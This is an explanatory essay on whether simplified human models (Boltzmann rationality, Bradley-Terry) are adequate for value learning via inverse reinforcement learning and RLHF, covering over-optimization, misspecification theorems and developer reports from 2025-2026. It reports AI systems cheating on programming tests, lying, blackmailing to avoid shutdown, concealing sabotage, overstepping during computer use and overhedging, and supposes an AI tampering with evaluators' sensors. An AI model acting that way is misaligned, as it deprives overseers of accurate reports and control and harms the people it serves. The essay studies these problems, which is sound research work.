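# Whether approximate human models are good enough for practical value learning

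## What value learning is and why its model of the human is approximate

Value learning is a branch of AI research that aims to infer what people want from their behaviour, judgments or words, so that an AI system can act on it. Nobody can observe a want directly, so the learner needs an assumed rule linking what a person does or says to what they want. Researchers call this rule the human model or, in some papers, the behavioural model. Every human model in use is far simpler than a human. The question is whether such a model estimates what people want well enough in practice, or whether its errors become serious once a capable system acts on the estimate.

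### Learning a reward from people

Researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward, a numerical score for each action in each situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action (for a chatbot, each answer) in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. This works well when someone can write the reward down, as with points in a video game. Nobody has a formula for scrambling an egg properly or giving a helpful answer, so value learning estimates the reward from people instead. The true reward is the score that matches what the person wants, and the learned reward is the AI's estimate of it.

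One method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong reward as long as the copy drives well, but someone who wants to know what the driver values needs the right one. Even a perfect human model leaves some ambiguity about the reward, because several rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, a commuter who takes the train every day may like trains or may hate parking.

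The other main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects judgments from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A network learned a reward that fitted their choices, and the policy trained on that reward while the contractors kept comparing new clips. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious scoring formula.

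For language models the pipeline has settled into a standard form, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out step by step. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. In one public dataset a prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the evaluator prefers the second. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a network that turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single score $\hat r(x,y)$. Finally they train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

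$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers include the penalty because the learned reward is imperfect, and without it the policy can find answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward.

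The policy that exactly optimizes this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\tau)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller $\tau$ therefore means stronger optimization pressure. One extra point of learned reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and by about 148 at $\tau = 0.2$, whether or not that point reflects true reward. Under enough pressure, the true reward can fall while the learned reward rises, which researchers call over-optimization.

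Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. This method still relies on a model of the human because it assumes the same link between what people want and what they choose. Automatic checkers, where they exist, need no such model. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is right, but Liu and colleagues point out that such checks leave out helpfulness, tone and much of safety.

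### The two standard human models

The simplest human model has people always taking the best available action. Since people make mistakes, most work on IRL uses something softer. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person in situation $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted. The probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with this value. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. With $\beta = 1$ and three actions worth 2, 1 and 0, the person chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9%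 of the time.

For comparisons the standard is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of their reward difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(A) - r(B))\big)}.$$

If A's score minus B's is 0, the probability of preferring A is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. These figures come from the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Value learning inverts the formula, so if a share $p$ of evaluators prefer A, the inferred difference is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. This method can recover only differences between scores, because adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the choices.

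Both formulas describe someone who knows what is best and sometimes fails to choose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann person would need perfect estimates of every action's value. But people often make mistakes because their beliefs are wrong. Researchers have patched the formulas, for instance by giving each evaluator a separate $\beta$, but a single number for reliability cannot represent someone who judges poems well and tax advice badly.

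### Why the model is never exact

Steinhardt and Evans give some everyday examples in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In one, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. If the human model assumes people have full information, the learner concludes that this person wanted a walk. In another, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on her choices with a noisily optimal human model, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. IRL with a second model, which allowed for people overweighting the present, never gave this a high probability.

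Researchers can keep improving such models with findings from psychology on discounting, risk and forgetting. But Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how people's wants produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, and they doubt that anyone can remove all the error, except possibly in very narrow domains.

Even in principle, a value learner also cannot model a person exactly. It chooses among hypotheses, and theorists call a problem realizable when one of those hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that virtually all reinforcement learning theory had dealt with the realizable case, though the real world is more complex than any model could capture. People are especially hard to model. A learner cannot hold a hypothesis more complex than itself, as Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate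 about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, and a person is about as complex as the learner. A complete model of one person would leave no room for the alternatives the learner has to weigh against it. The person and the learner may also be modelling each other. If an evaluator chooses an answer based partly on what the AI will do with it, an exact model of the evaluator would contain a model of the AI, which would contain a model of the evaluator. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes this as Alice simulating Bob simulating Alice, which never ends. The true person therefore lies outside the learner's hypotheses, which makes the problem non-realizable and the human model misspecified. A much larger AI would have room for more complex hypotheses, but it would still face this endless regress.

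A model that departs from the truth can still make useful predictions, and how it departs matters more than whether it does. Gelb's example is a learner that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin with a fixed bias. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the learner settles on 50%, which is wrong about the mechanism but a fair summary of the results. If the flips come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the same learner never gets a good approximation.

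A commenter under Gelb's essay asked whether learning needs exact simulation at all. For example, a learner might face one of two functions on networks, both too hard to compute in general. The two functions give different values for a network in which every point connects to every other, so the learner can tell which one it faces by asking for the value on that network, without being able to run either function itself. A respondent accepted this but called such cases contrived. That seems right for modeling a whole person, but it leaves open how much of a person a value learner needs to model.

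A model can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that a Bayesian learner, which shifts its trust toward whichever hypotheses predict best, has a guarantee on its predictions even without realizability. Its total prediction loss exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting weight. For a starting weight of one in a thousand, that is about 7 units over the entire future. This guarantee does not cover quantities the learner never observes, such as what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

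### Errors that average out and errors that lean

So the human model will contain errors, which may be random or systematic. Random errors average out over many judgments, but systematic errors don't, because they go in the same direction each time. A small calculation with the Bradley-Terry formula shows the difference.

Let answer A be truly better than answer B by 1. Evaluators who fit the model exactly prefer A 73% of the time, and the learner recovers the difference of 1. Now flip 10% of the labels at random, as if people had clicked the wrong button. The share preferring A becomes

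$$0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.1 \approx 0.68,$$

and the inferred difference is about 0.78. The learner underrates A's lead, but the order survives, and it would survive any flip rate below one half.

Random error can still cause problems. If 10% of comparisons are flipped, no answer can win more than 90% of them, so the inferred difference between two answers cannot exceed about 2.2, however large the real difference is. A system weighing a sure moderate gain against a gamble on a large one could then choose wrongly. Designers who know roughly how often people make mistakes can include that rate in the human model. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017, assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one option is far better.

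Experiments support the milder part of this claim. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how reward models performed when some or all of their training labels were random. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random and 0.757 with half random. Its score fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random.

Suppose that B, the worse answer in the original pair, is longer, and that evaluators add 1.5 to its value for its length. The difference they perceive is then $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Only 38% of them prefer A, so the learner infers a difference of −0.5 and ranks B above A. Collecting more comparisons makes the learner more confident in this wrong ranking. The error can't be detected from the comparisons alone, because people who truly valued length that much would produce the same data. Telling the two cases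 apart requires information from another source.

The 1.5 is an invented number and a large one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tilt toward longer answers in human preference data. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the data, so a modest tilt may not stay modest. It is also hard to tell how much of the tilt is error. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the one built to be better. The researchers brought back 12 annotators for 300 further judgments with the lengths reversed, but still cautioned that they could not separate a bias toward length from a preference for the useful analysis a longer answer may contain.

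Real errors can also depend on what people are looking at without being biased in one fixed direction. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated evaluators who make more mistakes in certain cases, such as when comparing two clips that look alike. In some of these settings a leading method for filtering out bad labels did significantly worse, and in most settings methods with no filter beat it. In one simulated walking task, however, errors that depended on the size of the joint forces were easier to filter than random ones.

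### Three views and five questions

Researchers who accept that human models are approximate still disagree about what to do. Some think crude models are good enough for practical purposes. Others think the models' errors grow under strong optimization and as AI becomes more capable than people, so that a model adequate today fails when the stakes are highest. A third group would replace ambitious value learning, which tries to infer what people ultimately want well enough to act on it in situations no person has judged, with narrow value learning, which seeks only the behaviour or subgoals people want within some limited range. They argue that this removes the need for an exact human model.

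Five questions divide these views:

1. Does a nearly correct human model give a nearly correct reward? If a slight error about people can produce a large error about what they want, improving the model bit by bit offers little comfort.
2. How much does optimization enlarge an error in the learned reward?
3. What happens when the AI is more capable than the people judging it? Evaluators may then err in ways that nobody is placed to notice.
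4. Does narrow learning stay narrow, or do useful systems drift into situations their training never covered?
5. Can a system allow for the errors in its human model, for example by staying uncertain and asking, when it cannot write down the true person even as a possibility?

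## The case that crude human models are good enough

Researchers who hold this view don't think the Bradley-Terry formula describes anybody accurately, but they think training an AI to behave well takes much less than an accurate description, and that developers can find and fix most of the errors that remain. Jan Leike, who co-authored the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games and now works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that "simple interventions are very effective at steering the model towards more aligned behavior."

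### Judging is easier to model than acting

Inverse reinforcement learning has to explain why a person acted as they did, so its human model must cover the person's beliefs, plans and skill. For example, a learner that doesn't realize a person thought a closed cafe was open can conclude that they walked there because they wanted a walk. Learning from comparisons of two finished results depends less on the human model. The evaluator has seen both results, so their earlier expectations matter less, and their ability to produce either result doesn't matter at all.

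In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, most evaluators were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. Policies trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot also learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, though no person could have demonstrated the movement with its body.

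The Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons per game, the policies had improved substantially on most of the seven games, but the Qbert policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The robot tasks also suited human judges because the researchers had removed the true reward's penalty for large joint forces, which people can't see in a video.

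In the racing game Enduro, evaluators tended to reward any progress toward passing another car. A policy exploring at random rarely completes a pass, so it learns little from the game's own score. The policy trained on human judgments beat the one trained on the score, even though its learned reward was a poor estimate of that score. This supports the case for crude models, but it also means that good behaviour is weak evidence that a system has learned the true reward.

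### The right order can be enough

A system that always gives its highest-scoring answer only needs the learned reward to rank the best answer first. Suppose three answers are truly worth 5, 3 and 0, and the learned reward scores them 1.2, 1.1 and −4. Every score is wrong, but the system still picks the best answer.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved how quickly standard RLHF can reach this point. "Greedy" here means that the system trains on its current best estimate of the reward, with no special allowance for uncertainty. Kang measures regret as

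$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x, a^*(x)) - r(x, \hat a(x))\big],$$

where $a^*(x)$ is the truly best answer to prompt $x$ and $\hat a(x)$ is the answer that the learned reward ranks first. After $n$ comparisons the expected regret is at most $Ce^{-cn}$, with constants $C$ and $c$ that depend on the set of rewards the learner considers. Halving this bound takes a fixed number of extra comparisons. Earlier guarantees covered the whole policy, including the probability of every answer that isn't the best, and their bound shrinks like $1/n$, so halving it takes twice the data. Kang also showed that if the system keeps collecting comparisons as it trains, its total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long it runs.

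Kang's proof assumes that under every candidate reward, the best answer beats every other available answer by at least a fixed margin. Each candidate therefore either picks the truly best answer essentially every time or loses at least a fixed amount. A candidate that loses this much also predicts the evaluators' choices measurably worse than the true reward does, and the chance that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

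Kang's theorem also assumes realizability, which means that the true reward is one of the candidates and evaluators choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula (or its extension to more than two answers) predicts. The accompanying simulation used six possible answers and a program that generated choices from the formula. The result therefore shows how fast a system learns when the human model is right, but the dispute is about models that are only approximately right. The earlier evaluators, who add 1.5 to an answer's value for its length, also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with a different reward. If that reward is among the candidates and meets the margin condition, the theorem implies that the system will learn exponentially fast to pick the answers these evaluators overrate.

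Ordinary RLHF depends on the size of each score as well as the order of the scores, so an overrated answer becomes more common even if it never ranks first.

### Many evaluators and repeated rounds

Developers don't have to get the reward right on the first attempt. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training let evaluators see such behaviour and mark it down.

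Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They hired about 40 contractors, most of whom ranked four to nine answers at a time, and gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Evaluators preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

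To check whether the reward model had only learned the quirks of those contractors, Ouyang and colleagues brought in new contractors who had supplied no training data. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model could predict the choices of a contractor it had not trained on nearly as well as another contractor could.

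These checks can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share. For example, InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by explaining that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They could spot the error because everybody knows roughly what happens to the pumpkin. People find it harder to notice when a model tells them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy.

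The 85% figure also measures something narrower than what people want. The evaluators in the main test were the same contractors who had supplied the training data. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they were usually judging answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what the writer intended. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second judgment to average with the first. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the preferences of this group and of the researchers instructing it, and they don't claim to have captured human values in general. Their results show that a crude human model can produce answers that such evaluators clearly prefer. But nobody asked the customers who wrote the prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether the reward model recovered what those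 customers wanted.

### What language models already know about people

The Bradley-Terry formula contains almost no information about people, but a modern language model learns a great deal about them in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it feedback. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power that pretraining had. This suggests that feedback mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. If so, the formula doesn't need to supply all the information about what people want.

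*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) builds a broader argument on this. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to stress how hard it would be to specify what people value. One of them, Nate Soares, illustrated the danger with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and gives sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett argues that developers could soon ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment.

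MIRI's researchers reply that understanding was never the main difficulty. An AI may know what people want and still not pursue it, which they sum up as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might not care. He claims that writing down a good value function and getting an AI to pursue it were separate problems, and that the first now looks easier than MIRI expected. That seems a fair reading of the evidence from ordinary questions. But a value function also has to hold up when a powerful system searches for whatever outcome the function rates highest, and answering ordinary questions well doesn't test this. Other critics of Barnett make the related point that stronger optimization requires a more exact objective.

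Experiments at Anthropic show that a model can describe good conduct in detail without following it, and that training it on those descriptions can narrow the gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then had Sonnet 4 write conversations in which an assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, and revise each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave. Training on these conversations cut the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the final revision.

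The same work describes the limits of the older approach. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues say this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for models that act through software tools. They also tried using the preference model from RLHF to select good examples for the blackmail-type scenarios. This worked even less well than simply keeping examples where the assistant behaved properly, which had only lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated about proper behaviour in such situations.

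### How close is close enough

People's values differ, and perhaps would even after long reflection. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, infers that a range of values is acceptable. A future shaped by an AI with values in that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other person's values. Showing that an AI's values match human values imperfectly therefore doesn't settle whether training can get them close enough.

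Grace was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who argued that human value is fragile. For instance, an AI whose values lacked boredom might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks badly wrong without a nose, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, someone writing down human values by hand is more likely to leave out boredom than a system that learns them from many examples.

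One published reply to Grace accepts Grace's argument when errors are small everywhere. If the learned score is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the outcome that scores highest is worse than the true best by at most $2\epsilon$, because the score can overrate the former by at most $\epsilon$ and underrate the latter by at most $\epsilon$. Under some conditions, a similar linear bound holds between errors in the human model and errors in the learned reward. But errors can be tiny on average and still be huge for one outcome. If the learned score is exactly right for all but one of a million possible outcomes, and overrates that one by 1,000, the average error is 0.001, but a system able to bring about that outcome may well choose it. The reply gives the example of an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. Everything looks fine to the evaluators, so a reward fitted to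 their judgments scores the tampering highly.

The reply makes a similar point about faces. An image generator produces typical faces, which resemble its training data, but searching for the image that a face detector scores highest yields something that isn't a face. How much people disagree in ordinary situations may likewise be a poor guide to how much they would disagree in extreme ones. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) gives the example of a religious morality and a rule-based one that both endorse charity and forbid stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, the religious one demands endless songs of praise inside giant jewelled cubes, while the rule-based one demands strict libertarianism. Grace's original argument is therefore strongest for systems that stay in situations like those in their training.

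### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Leike was less confident in early 2025. Reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of training, and new models from several companies cheated on programming tests, lied, or blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now tracks such behaviour mainly through automated audits, in which one language model tries to provoke a second into misbehaving and a third grades the result. In these audits, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, behaved far better than models from six months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. The grader is also a language model, so if it and the tested model misunderstand what people want in the same way, the audits could miss the mistake.

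Leike also reports that blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. The result is weak evidence in Sonnet 4.5's own case because, as Kutasov and colleagues explain, Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios built like the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on those scenarios, so its low rate is stronger evidence.

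Other people close to the work also judge current models favorably, with reservations. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In February 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as well aligned overall, but said it was better at concealing sabotage than its predecessor and sometimes overstepped when operating a computer.

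Training is also only part of why deployed models behave well, so not all the good behaviour users see is evidence for the learned reward. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use in September 2026, came with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built better monitoring.

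Leike's main reservation is that developers are still working in "easy mode", where they can read and understand what a model produces. They rely on this to write training data, study transcripts and judge progress. Leike wrote this in January 2026, and by September Anthropic was reporting better novel mathematical and scientific reasoning in its latest model, so this may not last. If developers can no longer understand what models produce, Leike expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way, and calls the resulting problem unsolved.

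Leike's plan is to hand the problem over before then to an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy than they are. Developers would build this AI, check its work while they can still follow it, and let it work out how to align more capable systems. A commenter under the post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes, which would affect every stage of the research. Adding more such researchers would therefore not average out their errors.

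## The case that small errors about people become large ones

Critics of crude models of humans mostly accept that today's AI systems behave fairly well. They worry about errors that more data can't remove and that do more harm as the system acting on them becomes more capable. Their argument starts from a thought experiment in which the learner has unlimited data about a person.

### A complete record of behaviour

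Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what one person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks this problem remains wide open, even though it is easier than the one real learners face with limited data and computing power.

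With the table, prediction is trivial. If the person is a city planner, the AI can look up what the planner would do and copy it, but then it designs cities exactly as well as the planner does, with the same traffic jams. To do better, it has to decide which of the planner's choices were mistakes. Suppose the planner widens a road and congestion gets worse. Someone who misjudged the effect would do this, but so would someone who just likes wide roads. The table also shows what the planner would do after learning how traffic would respond, but this helps only if the AI assumes that informed choices are a better guide to what people want than uninformed ones.

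So everything the AI does differently from the planner depends on its model of the planner's mistakes. Machine learning normally chooses the model that predicts better, but that test doesn't help here because copying the table already predicts perfectly. Christiano also doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write down than a full model of human behaviour. A principled account of what the human brain optimizes would probably arrive at something like reproductive success, which isn't what the planner wants.

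Christiano concedes that simple error models have been good enough so far in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. He also calls the approach promising, because researchers can build such systems now and fix problems as they appear. But he has doubts about using it for tasks like designing a city, running a company or setting policy, whose consequences spread well beyond any simple domain.

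A commenter on Christiano's essay replied that an AI may only need to understand the mistakes that bear on catastrophic actions. It could avoid disaster without knowing whether people want their new city to be more like New York or Jakarta. This would make the problem much smaller, although someone would still have to work out which mistakes matter.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this difficulty as a theorem. It describes a person as a reward $R$ plus a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, so it is a human model in the sense used so far. The AI knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

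Suppose Ana drinks tea every morning except Monday, when she is in a hurry and grabs the coffee by the door. At least four explanations fit:

- Ana wants tea, and hurrying makes her slip up on Mondays.
- Ana is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she takes, which is coffee on Mondays and tea on other days.
- Ana is perfectly anti-rational. She dislikes whatever she takes and always picks the worst option.
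- Ana has no preferences and acts from habit.

All four explanations predict her behaviour without error, but they imply different actions for an assistant. On a Monday, the assistant should bring tea under the first and third explanations and coffee under the second, while under the fourth it doesn't matter which it brings. On a Tuesday, it should bring coffee under the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs $\pi$. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

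They also show how much an AI could lose by guessing. Suppose the best possible score under some reward is 1 and the worst is −1. A policy that scores $v$ under this reward scores $-v$ under the opposite one, so it falls short of the best score by $1 - v$ under the first and $1 + v$ under the second. These shortfalls add up to 2, so whatever policy the AI chooses, it could lose at least 1, which is half the largest possible loss. This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards and doesn't measure how likely such a loss is.

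The obvious fix is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any pair that explains Ana's behaviour also gives a way to compute it, by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can have a much shorter program than the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth explanations each add only a few lines of code to the program for her behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

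The sensible first explanation is probably much longer, though they conjecture this and don't prove it. It has to specify how strong each of a real person's biases is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner that strictly follows Occam's razor halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program, so twenty extra bits would make the sensible explanation about a million times less credible.

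They did prove that, for any reasonable programming language, simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the first explanation gives an account in which Ana wants coffee all week but reliably works against herself, except on Mondays. This account is barely longer than the original, and an assistant that believed it would bring her coffee every day.

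No practical system considers as many explanations of behaviour as the learner in this theorem. In the Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$, people are more likely to choose better actions, which rules out the anti-rational explanation from the start. So the theorem leaves open whether practical value learning works, but it does show that the human model supplies information that behaviour can't, and an error in that information may never cause a wrong prediction.

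People nevertheless work out each other's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a small set of these "normative assumptions", together with enough data, would be sufficient. Language models may already have learned many of them, since people often explain one another's behaviour in writing.

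However, the agreement is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and another in which people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. They say an assistant should not offer Bob cigarettes, because smoking out of addiction or denial doesn't mean he values it. A commenter argued that Bob does prefer to smoke and merely believes he doesn't, a disagreement that further observation of his smoking wouldn't settle.

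Looking at how a person reaches a decision might reveal what she wants when the decision itself does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, facing an opponent who bets with great confidence. The player stays in. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he probably will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. The steps in her reasoning would distinguish them, but only for an observer who already knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented her opponent.

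### When the wrong explanation predicts better

Alice, the procrastinator in an essay by Steinhardt and Evans, shows how an ordinary human model can go wrong on everyday behavior. Steinhardt and Evans set the effort of writing her paper at 1 and had the learner estimate her reward for finishing it. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. Each day she waits therefore looks like evidence that the reward is below 1, so the model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she didn't care.

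When Alice finally wrote the paper, that model's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started nine days earlier, because the model now treated her whole record as random behaviour. An assistant relying on the model on day seven might have removed the paper from her calendar. In this case, adding a known finding from psychology, that people overweight the present, was enough to fix the model. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would have widened the gap between the original model and the corrected one.

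Their other example is harder to fix. A person does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model with the right goal can predict every day correctly only if it also has the right plan. If it gets two days wrong, it scores 98%, while a model in which the person enjoys dull work scores 99%. Training for predictive accuracy would then select the wrong account of what the person wants. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, but the selected model will predict more dull work, and an assistant built on that model might give the person more of it.

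One objection is that a model with the right goal should predict the details of behaviour better, since a student working toward an exam studies differently from one who likes studying. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but they point to a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected models that used this structure to predict text better. Models that mostly ignored it did better, because the trees matter only in fairly rare cases. Long-term goals may similarly affect few individual predictions while mattering a great deal to the person. One possible remedy is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and train hardest on those.

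In both examples, a modest flaw in the human model produces a badly wrong reward. Later theorems address how often this happens and under what conditions.

### Leaving out something people value

A learned reward may be right about everything it covers but leave something out because evaluators can't see it, like the joint forces in the 2017 robot videos.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a system optimizes such a reward. Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example requires the squares of the four values to sum to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement, because well-being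 is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each. The true reward is then about 17.6. The table shows what happens as the system shifts resources toward the two things it is rewarded for.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward the system optimizes | True reward |
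|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

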